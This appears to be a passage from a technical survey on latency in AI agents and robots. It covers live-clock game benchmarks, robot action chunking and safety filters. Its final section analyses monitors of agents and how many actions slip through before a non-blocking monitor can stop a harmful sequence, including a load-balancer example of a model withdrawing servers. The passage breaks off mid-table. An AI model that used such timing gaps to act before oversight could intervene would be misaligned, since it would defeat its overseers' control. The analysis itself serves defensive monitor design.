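The game accepts about five actions per second, so a model that responds in less than 200 milliseconds loses accuracy without gaining anything. Win rates clearly collapse at the bottom of the table, but it is unclear where they peak. Each pair of models played 40 matches, so the difference between 72.5 and 80 percent is three wins.

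Kang and colleagues also simulated a day of trading in Nvidia and Amazon shares. A 14-billion-parameter model earned 17.2 percent with a latency of 1.30 seconds and 23.1 percent with a latency of 0.80 seconds. The faster version used 8-bit numbers, which barely reduce quality, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of speed. A model half the size lost 3.3 percent at 0.62 seconds and 12.9 percent at 0.39 seconds. Responding faster may simply have let a model that trades badly lose more money, though its two versions also differ in numerical precision. The simulated exchange gave faster agents better prices by design, so the results cannot show how much speed is worth in a real market.

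### Slowing the environment down

Comparing paused and live clocks shows that delay matters, but not how much delay is too much for a model. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) slowed the environment in steps without changing the model. They used 100 small visual games written by coding agents. In one, the player enters a code by clicking keys that keep moving. For each game, a program with access to the hidden state showed that the game could be solved.

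Slowing a game by a factor $s$ divides the action age, measured in game time, by $s$. Aggarwal and Welleck observe that agents often need more than ten seconds per action, so the second column shows how much game time passes during a ten-second decision. The results are for GPT-6 Astra at its very high reasoning setting.

| Speed of the game | Game time during a 10-second decision | Games solved |
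|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 s | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 2.5 s | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 0.63 s | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 0.16 s | 57% |
| Paused | 0 s | 75% |

This is the best evidence so far that delay itself causes most of the failures, because the model, the games and the controls stayed the same. The largest improvement came when the game time per decision fell from about 2.5 seconds to 0.6. Delay theory predicts a sharp threshold for each unstable plant. The gradual rise in the table is consistent with that prediction, because each of the 100 games has its own pace and many sharp thresholds could add up to a smooth curve.

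The remaining 18-point gap between the slowest clock and the paused one is harder to explain. On the slowest clock, the game advances only 0.16 seconds during a ten-second decision. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks remain difficult as long as anything moves. GPT-6 Astra also failed a quarter of the games on the paused clock, where delay played no part.

Tang and colleagues ran a similar test with their Token Clock, varying how much simulated time passed for each generated token. Claude Opus 5 at low effort completed 30 percent of the tasks at 32 tokens per simulated second, 44 percent at 64, 56 percent at 128 and 62 percent when generating tokens took no simulated time. Kimi K3 stayed near 23 percent at the two lower rates and rose to 58 percent at 128. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 54 and 60 percent throughout, presumably because it wrote too little for the rate to matter.

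At high effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70 percent of the tasks on a paused clock, 30 percent on the Token Clock and an average of 13 percent on a live clock. The Token Clock excludes delays from the network, the queue and reading the prompt. For this model, generating tokens was therefore enough to cause most of the loss, which a faster connection would not have prevented.

### Longer reasoning, later actions

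More reasoning improves a model's decisions but delays them, and on a live clock the delay roughly cancels the improvement or outweighs it. When Tang and colleagues paused the environment, higher reasoning effort helped all six models they tested. On the live clock, it lowered the results of six of the nine models with adjustable effort, and none of the other three gained more than 1.4 points. Aggarwal and Welleck found the same with GPT-6 Astra. More effort raised its success rate from 58 to 75 percent on a paused clock, but only from 8 to 9 percent on a live one.

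Deadlines of several minutes can also be too short. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a simulated smartphone whose clock advances while the model generates text. In one task, the agent has to message colleagues, then order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. The table compares GPT-5's success on such timed tasks with its success on tasks that require many actions in the right order.

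| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Long series of actions | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When generating text took no simulated time, GPT-5 at high effort completed 34.4 percent of the timed tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. Both models are more than a year old, and current ones probably do better. But the reversal in the table does not depend on weak models, because GPT-5, which reasoned best, never finished in time when generation counted against the clock. GPT-5 also failed for other reasons, since it still failed about two thirds of the tasks when generation was instant. Some tasks need several actions within a narrow window, and the program around the model allowed only one tool call at a time.

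Models seldom track how much time they have left. In a game of Gomoku (five in a row) with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned the limit in its reasoning but then kept rechecking coordinates for 12.5 seconds. Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra sort 2,326 failures on the live clock by main cause. The model attributed 19 percent to reasoning for too long, 13 percent to misjudging whether to act or wait, and 9 percent to missing a change in the environment. Most of the rest were unfinished trials or errors in using the interface.

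Three fast models without adjustable reasoning almost never failed by thinking too long. They misjudged whether to act or wait in 26 percent of their failures, about twice the share for the other models. A fast model can act at the right moment only if it recognises that moment.

### Standing still while thinking

The cost of a slow decision also depends on what the agent does in the meantime. In a simulated rescue called HAZARD, an agent carries valuable objects out of the way of fire, flood or wind. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, made the disaster continue during the model's computation. The simulator runs at 30 frames per second, so a decision that takes $t$ seconds advances it by

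$$F = \lceil 30\,t \rceil$$

frames, rounded up to a whole number. A four-second decision costs 120 frames, during which the agent stands still. Fires and floods last at most 1,500 frames, or 50 seconds. The value rate in the table is the share of the objects' total value that the agent saved, averaged over the three disasters.

| Agent | Latency | Actions per episode | Value rate, paused | Value rate, live |
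|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0 s | 26 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 s | 11 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 s | 9 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.9 s | 6 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 9.8 s | 5 | 0.46 | 0.11 |

When decision time counted, GPT-5 did only slightly better than a list of fixed rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did worse, and the older GPT-3.5 beat all three. Most of the drop in performance seems to come from lost opportunities to act. Claude 4.6 Sonnet took nearly ten seconds per decision, which left time for five actions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol is harsh, since a real robot could keep walking while it computes. But standing still might be the better fallback for a robot walking towards a fire.

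Zheng and colleagues also describe a fire scenario in which GPT-5 kept switching from one object to another and lost time with each reversal. This is the closest behaviour to oscillation in any of these tests. Random variation in the model's answers is enough to explain it, so it does not confirm the limit cycles predicted by delay theory, although delay does increase the time lost with each reversal.

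One remedy, similar to the minimum holding times discussed earlier, is to have the model rank several objects in a single call and let the agent work through the list. A program calculates how much the agent, the objects and the hazards have changed since that call, and calls the model again only when the change passes a threshold. This brought the average latency down to 0.4 seconds and the value rate up to 0.40. When a second model checked each action in the background, the value rate rose to 0.44.

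Part of that improvement came from training. The planner and the checker were versions of GPT-3.5 that Zheng and colleagues had trained on 1,000 examples from GPT-5. Such training alone raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.25 to 0.35 when it made every decision in the ordinary way.

### Thinking and acting in parallel

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye et al., 2025) divides fast and slow work between two models that run at the same time, an arrangement also common in robots. Its test, Real-Time Reasoning Gym, has three games. In Freeway the player crosses a road with traffic, in Snake the food disappears after a while, and in Overcooked the player cooks with a partner who follows their own plan.

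As on the Token Clock, time passes in tokens, and the game advances one step each time the agent generates a set number of them, from 4,000 to 32,000 depending on the setting. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, the player keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and stands idle in Overcooked. Wen and colleagues ran each agent four times on each of eight versions of the game, for a total of 32 runs per setting.

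The *reactive* agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning and can finish within every step. The *planning* agent used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which may reason across many steps before carrying out a series of actions. The third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned continuously about the state it had last received. Towards the end of each step, DeepSeek-V3 chose the action based on the newest state and whatever DeepSeek-R1 had written so far.

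Scores run from 0 to 1. At medium difficulty, averaged over the three games, they were:

| Tokens per step | Planning | Reactive | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The planning agent's performance barely fell when its time per step was halved from 32,000 to 16,000 tokens, but collapsed when that was halved again to 8,000. The reactive agent acted at every step but could not plan far ahead. At 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

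A position in Snake shows how the two models complement each other. The reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself three moves later. The planning agent identified the trap but was still analysing a position from two moves earlier, so it kept moving in the default direction. In AgileThinker, the fast model used the planning model's unfinished analysis of the trap to steer towards safer food.

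When Wen and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 at 4,000 tokens and made it answer, its average score was only 0.01, because an interrupted analysis rarely yielded a usable action. The fast model in AgileThinker also needed enough tokens to finish without being cut off, about 5,000 per step in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

AgileThinker did not always do best. It scored slightly worse than planning alone when time was plentiful. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 on hard games at 4,000 tokens per step, it averaged 0.39, while the reactive agent averaged 0.42. A better fast model may need less guidance from the slow model, which may also produce little useful output in time at that pace.

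Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison using wall-clock time, and AgileThinker again did best in all three games. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so each step of the game lasted six minutes. The experiment is informative about how to divide a fixed amount of computation between two models, but six-minute steps are too slow for steering a vehicle.

### Moving the thinking out of the game

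A slow model can also do its work before the clock starts. Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol as a teacher that writes instructions for Jev between games. They call the method Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement, or TORSI. It has five steps:

1. Jev plays ten practice tasks on the live clock, and the program records every observation, action and delay.
2. The teacher looks for the causes of failure and returns to saved moments in those games. With the game paused or slowed, it tries out other actions to see what would have worked.
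3. It drafts instructions, and Jev tries them at its real speed, which exposes advice that works only on a paused clock.
4. The teacher revises the draft, and Jev plays ten different tasks with the final version.
5. The new instructions replace the old ones only if the average score on those tasks has risen.

The instructions are short rules. In Mario, for example, the student must release the jump button before it starts another jump. In Snake, it must keep an escape route and not chase food into a dead end. The teacher takes 19 seconds per response, but this never delays an action because Jev decides alone during the games.

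Two rounds raised Jev's average on separate test tasks from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six games. The second round's instructions failed the check in step 5 for Mario and Temple, so Jev kept the first round's instructions for those two games. Most of the first-round gain depended on practice by both the teacher and the student. After one round, the average was 19.4 when both practiced, 14.1 when only the teacher did, 13.1 when only the student did, and 13.1 when the instructions were written from the recordings alone.

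The same instructions helped three other models, though unevenly. StartLux 4B's average score rose from 12.2 to 25.1, but about four fifths of the gain came from Temple, where its score went from 2.0 to 64.5. StartLux 27B's average rose from 16.6 to 20.4, but it got worse at Tetris and Temple. MiMo gained only 1.4 points. All three models played the games for which the teacher had written the rules, so the experiment did not test the method in an unfamiliar environment. The method also needs states that the teacher can save and restore, so it cannot be practised on a live database or a moving car.

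GPT-6 Astra found its own way to prepare fast actions when Aggarwal and Welleck let it write and run code. In the game with the moving keys, it wrote a script that located each key in the screenshot and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. With code, its success on the live clock rose from 9 to 31 percent. On versions of the games that did not require quick action, code raised success only from 66 to 74 percent, so most of the gain probably came from speed. For comparison, one person who saw 20 of the games for the first time solved nine of them.

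Code works only where the model can foresee what the script will need. Wen and colleagues found that programs written by DeepSeek-R1 did well in Freeway, where a simple search finds a safe path, but poorly in Snake and Overcooked. A script that clicks every 200 milliseconds can also repeat a mistake 50 times while the model supervising it takes ten seconds to respond.

### Delay theory and the missing measurements

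The live tests agree with several general predictions from the earlier sections. Older information makes actions worse, even when the model and task stay the same. Plans and fast local controllers reduce this effect. Extra reasoning cannot make up for changes that happen after the model's observation.

But these experiments mostly test deadlines and collisions, so they resemble the braking car in the first section more than an unstable loop. A snake that turns one move too late has already failed, so it has no chance to overcorrect. None of the experiments measured how fast an uncorrected deviation grows, whether the agent's corrections grew over time, or at what delay a stable loop became unstable. The limits based on doubling time have therefore not been tested for language models.

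The scores are also poor measures of safety. Pan and colleagues score an agent by the furthest point it reaches in a game, and a later crash does not reduce the score. An agent that runs 2,000 pixels and falls into a pit gets the same score as one that stops safely at the edge. In the other tests, a failed task might mean a missed bargain or a collision, but a count of successes does not distinguish an agent that does nothing from one that does damage.

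Text descriptions make some of the tasks easier than they would be in practice. Both Pan et al. and Wen et al. gave the models exact positions, which removes the errors and delay of reading an image. The results also become outdated quickly. None of these tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, which needs fewer output tokens than its predecessor, so its performance might drop less when the environment does not pause.

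The adjustable clock of Aggarwal and Welleck would make a direct test of the theory fairly easy. An upright pendulum one metre long doubles its lean in about 0.22 seconds, and slowing the simulation by a factor $s$ stretches this to $0.22s$. An agent that takes 8.8 seconds per decision and corrects in fixed proportion to what it last saw should lose the pendulum whenever

$$0.22\,s < 8.8, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s < 40.$$

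If the agent predicts well, it may succeed on a faster clock than that. If it fails on a much slower clock, delay is not its main problem. Recording the pendulum's lean at every moment would also show whether the swings grow before the fall, as they should if late corrections cause the fall.

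## Robots that separate slow planning from fast control

Robots have no adjustable clock, so their designers divide control into layers that run at different speeds, like the slow supervisor and fast controller in Du and Chan's theory. At the top, a large model sets a goal based on the camera images and the user's request, typically one to ten times a second. A policy below it turns the goal into tens or hundreds of motor commands per second. At the bottom, a conventional controller compares each joint's position with the commanded one and corrects the motors, often about a thousand times a second.

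NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a model for humanoid robots in which one module interprets images and instructions 10 times a second and another issues 120 motor commands a second. The model takes 64 milliseconds to compute 16 commands, which last 133 milliseconds at that rate. The robot therefore receives 120 commands a second, but the images used to compute them change only 10 times a second.

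The upper layer can be slower still. In *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), it runs once a second, or immediately when the user speaks. It sends short instructions such as "pick up one slice of bread" to π0, a *vision-language-action model*, which turns images and instructions into movements. Both layers started from the same 3-billion-parameter model, so the lower layer is not always small.

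Delays have stayed above a tenth of a second in recent tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, ran the π0 model on a robot arm that takes 15 commands a second. New commands arrived 122 to 140 milliseconds after the observation they were based on. The model took 76 to 80 milliseconds of that, and the network and data handling took the rest.

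The network connection can affect delay more than the processor does. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimated delays for π0 of 3 milliseconds on a local data-centre processor and 273 milliseconds in a distant data centre reached over 4G. The estimates seem optimistic, because the paper lists 31 milliseconds for the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, while Wang and colleagues report 76 milliseconds for the same model and card.

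### Fifty commands at a time

The lower layer can keep up because each call to the model produces an action chunk. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) explains that the company's models, which include π0, produce 50 commands at once, enough for one second. With a delay of six steps, or 120 milliseconds, a typical cycle runs as follows:

1. At step 0 the program sends the model a new observation.
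2. While the model computes, the robot carries out the remaining commands of the previous chunk.
3. The new chunk arrives at step 6. Its first six commands were meant for moments that have already passed, so the robot starts with the seventh.
4. At step 25 the program sends the next observation, and the next chunk arrives at step 31.

The action age is 0.12 seconds and the sampling interval is 0.5 seconds, so a command can be based on information that is 0.62 seconds old. Within a chunk the robot runs *open loop*: new images do not change its commands. The joint controller still corrects an arm that sags under a load, but if a cup slides away, the gripper closes where the cup used to be. In 0.62 seconds, the lean of an upright pendulum one metre long would double almost three times.

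A program can avoid switching chunks while the robot is moving by letting it finish one chunk, stop, and wait for the next. Physical Intelligence used this *synchronous* method for its earlier models. It works because the commands are target positions, which the joint controller can hold while the robot waits. A robot controlled by force commands has no similarly safe way to wait. The pauses also slow the work and put the robot in situations absent from its training data.

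### What goes wrong at the seam

If the robot keeps moving while the model computes, the old and new action chunks may not fit together. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm approaching an obstacle, where the old chunk leads over it and the new one under it. Both plans are good, but the arm has already started to rise by the time the new chunk arrives. If the paths are 4 centimetres apart at the switch, the arm has to cover that distance in one 20-millisecond step, which means moving at 2 metres per second.

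Averaging the two chunks, a method called *temporal ensembling*, makes the jump smaller but can steer the arm into the obstacle. The chunks may differ even if the scene hasn't changed, because the model draws each plan partly at random from the strategies it has learned.

A smooth switch would not solve the problem that Wang and colleagues emphasise. The robot never carries out the first six commands of the new chunk. The seventh was planned for an arm that had followed those six, but the arm has followed the old chunk instead and may be somewhere else.

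### Real-time chunking

*Real-time chunking*, a method from Black and colleagues, makes each new chunk of commands continue the one in progress. The robot is certain to carry out the next few old commands while the model computes, so the method treats those commands as fixed and has the model fill in the rest. This adapts a technique from programs that fill in missing parts of an image.

The models in question generate a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them in a few steps. At each step, real-time chunking estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one and pushes it towards agreement. The strength of the push depends on the position $i$ in the chunk. For a chunk of $H$ commands, a delay of $d$ steps and a new observation every $s$ steps, the weight is

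$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s \\ 0 & i \ge H-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}.$$

With $H = 50$, $s = 25$ and $d = 6$, commands 0 to 5 have full weight. The weight falls to 0.88 at command 6 and 0.19 at command 15, and is zero from command 25 on because the old chunk has ended. The intermediate weights keep the new chunk on the same strategy as the old one but let it respond to the new image. The program needs a value for $d$ before the computation ends, so it estimates $d$ as the longest of the last ten delays. The extra calculation raises the model's own computation time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

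Black and colleagues tested the method on two-armed robots with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. They ran 480 episodes, or 28 hours of robot time, and added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds to the normal delay of 109 to 139 milliseconds.

Black and colleagues measured throughput, the share of a task completed divided by the time taken. The added delays did not reduce throughput with real-time chunking. The synchronous method became steadily slower, and temporal ensembling made the arms shake so violently at both added delays that it triggered the robots' protective stop. Real-time chunking also finished tasks sooner when the pauses were excluded, so it probably caused fewer mistakes. Its final score improved most clearly on the candle-lighting task, the only one without second attempts.

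However, a shirt or a network cable mostly stays where the robot leaves it, so jerky movement hurts performance on these tasks more than outdated information does. A delay of a third of a second would probably do more harm if the objects moved on their own. Black and colleagues also simulated 12 tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, with delays of up to four steps. Real-time chunking was more robust to these delays than the alternatives, but Wang and colleagues used the same simulator and found that every method did worse as the delay grew.

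### Training for the delay

Later methods prepare the model for delay during training. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) trains the model with random delays of up to 10 steps. The model receives the commands that would already be under way and learns to produce only the ones that follow. This removes the extra calculation on the robot. With the newer model π0.6, it cut the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds, and robots built boxes and made espresso about as quickly and successfully as with the original method.

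Wang and colleagues' method, REMAC, also trains with random delays, and ignores errors in commands that would arrive too late. It gradually replaces the correct examples with the model's own predictions, so that the model learns to recover from its own mistakes. In the simulated tasks, the success rates were:

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch without adjustment | 83% | 70% | 64% | 53% | 45% |
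| REMAC | 89% | 88% | 86% | 82% | 78% |

On a real arm, REMAC completed 81 percent of the steps in the hardest grasping task, compared with 75 percent for real-time chunking and 67 percent for the synchronous method. Real-time chunking got much worse when Wang and colleagues added delays of 75 and 150 milliseconds, although Black and colleagues' robots had coped with 200 milliseconds. The hardest task used a Rubik's cube only one centimetre narrower than the open gripper, and the robot took 15 commands a second instead of 50, so tolerance for delay evidently depends on the task and the set-up.

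Agouzoul compared four methods on 40 simulated tasks with a smaller model and delays of up to 20 steps, which is 400 milliseconds at 50 commands a second. The success rates are approximate:

| Method | No delay | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switch without adjustment | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking with training for up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| Prediction of the robot's own position (VLASH) | about 60% | 56% |
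| Correction of every command (A2C2) | 70% | 58% |

The two methods that kept performing well give the robot more up-to-date information. A2C2 adds a small network that uses the newest image to adjust the planned movement before every command. This network takes 7 milliseconds, while the main model takes about 400 on the same processor. VLASH predicts where the robot will be when the new chunk starts, much as a linear controller can allow for its pending commands. VLASH's result is an upper limit because the simulation supplied the true future position.

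Real-time chunking makes successive plans consistent, but it doesn't make the information behind them any newer. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) points out that neither version explicitly corrects for changes in the robot's state during the computation. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) argues that a steady supply of commands doesn't guarantee success either, because a robot can move without pausing and still react late.

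Most of these methods call the model continuously or at a fixed rate. *React When You Need To* (2026) proposes calling it when the surroundings change. The robot could then react sooner to a sudden event because it wouldn't have to wait for the next scheduled observation, but the computation takes just as long.

### A simple controller in reserve

None of the methods described so far guarantees that a movement is safe. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, adds a guarantee without requiring anyone to verify the large model. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a decision module that switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which it can still recover.

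Fighter aircraft use this design to avoid hitting the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the backup in Auto GCAS as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. Some engineers put most of their effort into verifying the backup and the mechanism that switches to it. Others have the system continually compute safe paths so that it can always fall back on the latest one.

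The earlier example of a vehicle at 10 metres per second shows why this helps a slow planner. The vehicle needs 10 metres to brake, so an agent that took 8.8 seconds to decide needed 98 metres to stop. If a simple monitor measures the distance to obstacles every 0.1 seconds and the brakes respond 0.05 seconds later, the monitor must intervene by the time an obstacle is 11.5 metres away, provided the vehicle does not speed up in the meantime, and the agent's latency no longer affects the stopping distance.

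A monitor must take over earlier when the plant is unstable. For the plant with a doubling time of 2 seconds and a point of no return at 1 metre, a monitor that takes 0.1 seconds to detect a problem and respond must take over before the deviation reaches 93 centimetres. A longer delay lowers this limit, as it did for the agent with two commands.

After an intervention, the decision module can return control to the capable controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does so only once the system is safe and stable again. If a module switches back too soon, the frequent switching could cause the instability that Eslami and Yu analysed.

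Engineers also have to design the switching rule separately for each system, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). An aircraft's rule depends on height, speed and terrain, but it is much harder to specify the states from which a sandwich-making robot can recover. Stopping is not always a safe backup either, because a humanoid that freezes mid-step falls over.

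### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the planner's command completely. The safety filters described earlier intervene more gently, and a *control barrier function* is one way to build them. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, and the filter requires

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The closer the system is to the edge, the lower the speed at which it is allowed to approach. If the planner's command would violate this limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the limit.

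If a robot chooses its speed $v$ towards a wall and $h$ is the remaining distance, then $\dot h = -v$ and the condition becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 2$ per second and 0.4 metres left, the robot may move at up to 0.8 metres per second. The filter reduces a command of 1 metre per second to 0.8 and leaves a command of 0.3 unchanged. If the filter checks continuously, the robot slows down as it approaches and never touches the wall.

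Now suppose that the filter checks only once a second and the robot holds its speed in between. At 0.8 metres per second it hits the wall after half a second, although its command satisfied the condition at the moment of the check. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive stricter conditions that make up for this. The simplest of them assumes that the state moves as fast as it can for the whole interval $T$. For a robot with a top speed of $v_{\max}$, it becomes

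$$v \le \alpha\,(h - v_{\max}T).$$

The filter thus treats the wall as closer by $v_{\max}T$, the distance the robot can cover between checks. If the robot is already within that distance of the wall, it has to back away. The margin grows in proportion to the interval $T$.

This margin is sufficient but not always necessary. When only the robot moves, it is enough to meet a less cautious condition from the same paper, which here requires $\alpha$ to be at most $1/T$. Smaller margins are useful because an overly strict filter can stop the robot from doing its job. In simulations, Breeden and colleagues' conditions let a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a turning spacecraft complete tasks that an older, larger margin had prevented.

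If something else moves too, the robot needs a margin whatever the value of $\alpha$. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second closes the gap by $1.6\,T$ between checks even if the robot stands still.

| Time between checks | Distance covered by a robot at 1 m/s | Distance covered by the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 2 cm | 3 cm |
| 0.1 s | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| 1 s | 1 m | 1.6 m |
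| 8.8 s | 8.8 m | 14 m |

A filter in the fast layer needs a few centimetres of space, while one that had to wait for a language model would need more than most rooms have. If the filter's information is already old when its command takes effect, the action age adds to $T$. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) extends the method to such delays.

Assuming that everything moves at top speed is often far too pessimistic, so *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) suggests updating the command when the state requires it rather than at fixed times. This again needs a fast program to monitor the state.

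### Wrong goals and missing hazards

A filter protects only against the hazards in its equations. In the wall example, $h$ depends on the measured distance to the wall, so a glass door that the sensors miss has no effect on it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that a learned controller keep its authority only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. But someone has to write down each assumption and find a way to measure it.

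Some hazards lie entirely in the goal, so a filter that checks speeds and distances would not catch them. One test request for Hi Robot was a vegetarian sandwich for someone allergic to pickles. A version of the upper model trained without synthetic conversations sometimes included ingredients that the user had ruled out.

Shi and colleagues found that the lower layer worked almost flawlessly when a human expert gave the instructions instead of the upper model. Most of the system's failures therefore came from the upper model's choice of goal. A better lower layer doesn't prevent these failures, because it carries out a wrong instruction as skilfully as a right one.

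Goals can also become outdated. In *Fast-in-Slow* (2025), each output of the slow part guides the fast part for a set number of steps, and training with older outputs teaches the fast part to use them. This keeps the movement smooth but does not help the robot detect that a goal has become wrong. If a user reaches for a bowl just after the slow part has decided to clear it away, the robot may keep pulling the bowl until the next decision. An expiry time would limit how long the robot follows an old goal, and a force sensor could stop the arm sooner.

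Like the game scores, the success rates in these experiments do not measure safety. When temporal ensembling made the arms shake, the protective stop worked as intended, but the results record only that the method could not run.

The trials are also few for judging how often rare accidents happen. Even if a robot completed 480 episodes over 28 hours without a dangerous movement, the true rate of such movements could be as high as one in 160 episodes, or one every nine hours, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A robot that works among people needs a far lower rate, and demonstrating one would take thousands of hours of operation, with contact forces, near misses and emergency stops recorded.

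## Monitors: how fast a check has to be

Safety filters on robots are fast because they only compare distances and speeds with a limit. Shell commands and payments have no such number to check, so a software agent's monitor is often itself a language model, which adds a second slow, sampled component to the loop. If the agent has to wait for the monitor's verdict, the delay slows it down; otherwise, actions can go through before the check finishes.

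### Waiting for the verdict

A blocking monitor that takes $M$ seconds raises the action age from $A$ to $A+M$, so it uses up delay margin just as slower reasoning would. It also lengthens a sequential agent's sampling interval, so the earlier limit for a fixed gain and a plant with growth rate $a$ becomes

$$A + M < \frac{\ln 2}{a},$$

the plant's doubling time. The highest gain that still works is $a/(e^{a(A+M)}-1)$.

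That ceiling is $5.3a$ without a monitor for the half-second agent and a plant with a doubling time of 2 seconds. A 68-millisecond check lowers it to $4.6a$, and a 1.2-second check to $1.25a$, barely above the minimum gain of $a$. No gain stabilizes the plant with a 10-second check. GPT-6 Astra's 8.8-second decision would take less than 1 percent longer with the shortest of these checks and more than twice as long with the longest.

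### Running alongside the agent

A non-blocking monitor leaves the action age unchanged. Suppose it starts a check every $P$ seconds, needs $M$ seconds for a verdict and a further $S$ seconds to stop the agent. In the worst case, a harmful action comes just after a check has begun, so the next check starts $P$ seconds later. An agent that takes $r$ actions per second can then carry out up to

$$r\,(P+M+S)$$

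actions before it stops.

*Held While Waiting* (2026) reports a median of 4.23 seconds for a call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and 0.97 seconds for a call to a web service standing in for a tool. An agent that alternates between the two acts every 5.2 seconds, which gives an estimate for $r$ of 0.19 per second. If a monitor reads the agent's log once a minute, takes 10 seconds to judge it and needs 5 seconds to stop the agent, about 14 actions can get through. Cutting the judging time to 68 milliseconds only reduces this to about 12.5, while keeping it at 10 seconds and reading the log every 10 seconds reduces it to about 5.

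How many actions are too many depends on the harm. Suppose the harm becomes irreversible with the $n$th action in a series, and the monitor can first recognise the danger at the $j$th. The agent needs $(n-j)/r$ seconds to get from one to the other, so the monitor is certain to prevent the harm only if

$$P + M + S < \frac{n-j}{r}.$$

If a single action does the damage, such as deleting a database that has no backup, then $n=j=1$ and the right-hand side is zero. Any non-blocking monitor is then too slow, and only a blocking one can help. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise points out that when an agent asks for approval only after an irreversible action, the person is only being notified and has no control.

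In the load-balancer experiment described earlier, a model could withdraw one of nine servers every 10 seconds. If the third withdrawal is the first to look suspicious, 60 seconds remain before the model can withdraw the last server. To prevent that, a monitor that takes 10 seconds to reach a verdict and 5 to stop the model must start a check at least every 45 seconds.

Detecting the danger earlier leaves more time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that every step of a long task can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the agent's entire trajectory. Such a monitor may detect a harmful plan at an earlier action, but it has to process more text, so $M$ may rise as $j$ falls.

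### Measured latencies

The fastest checks apply fixed rules, which catch only what someone thought to write a rule for. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) timed three such steps: checking whether the agent may use a tool, checking whether a message contains confidential data, and writing an entry in an audit log. Each took microseconds, while a full round took seconds because of the model.

Trained classifiers cover more cases and take tens of milliseconds. The one in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) outputs a single token, allow or block, so it spends nearly all its time processing the prompt. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) converts the prompt into a list of numbers and passes it to a simple statistical classifier. The guard in *Protect* (2025) outputs its verdict before its explanation, so the program can act without waiting for the explanation to finish.

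*An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) combines rules, a classifier, a restricted language model and several judge models in a roadside unit, and limits the whole check to 150 milliseconds. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a general language model to judge an agent's tool calls. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares ResponseGuard, which outputs only a label, with a guard that writes out its reasoning. The last column shows how far the vehicle from the earlier examples travels during each check.

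| Check | Latency | Distance at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, *Persona-Execution Separation* | 1–56 µs (medians) | under 1 mm |
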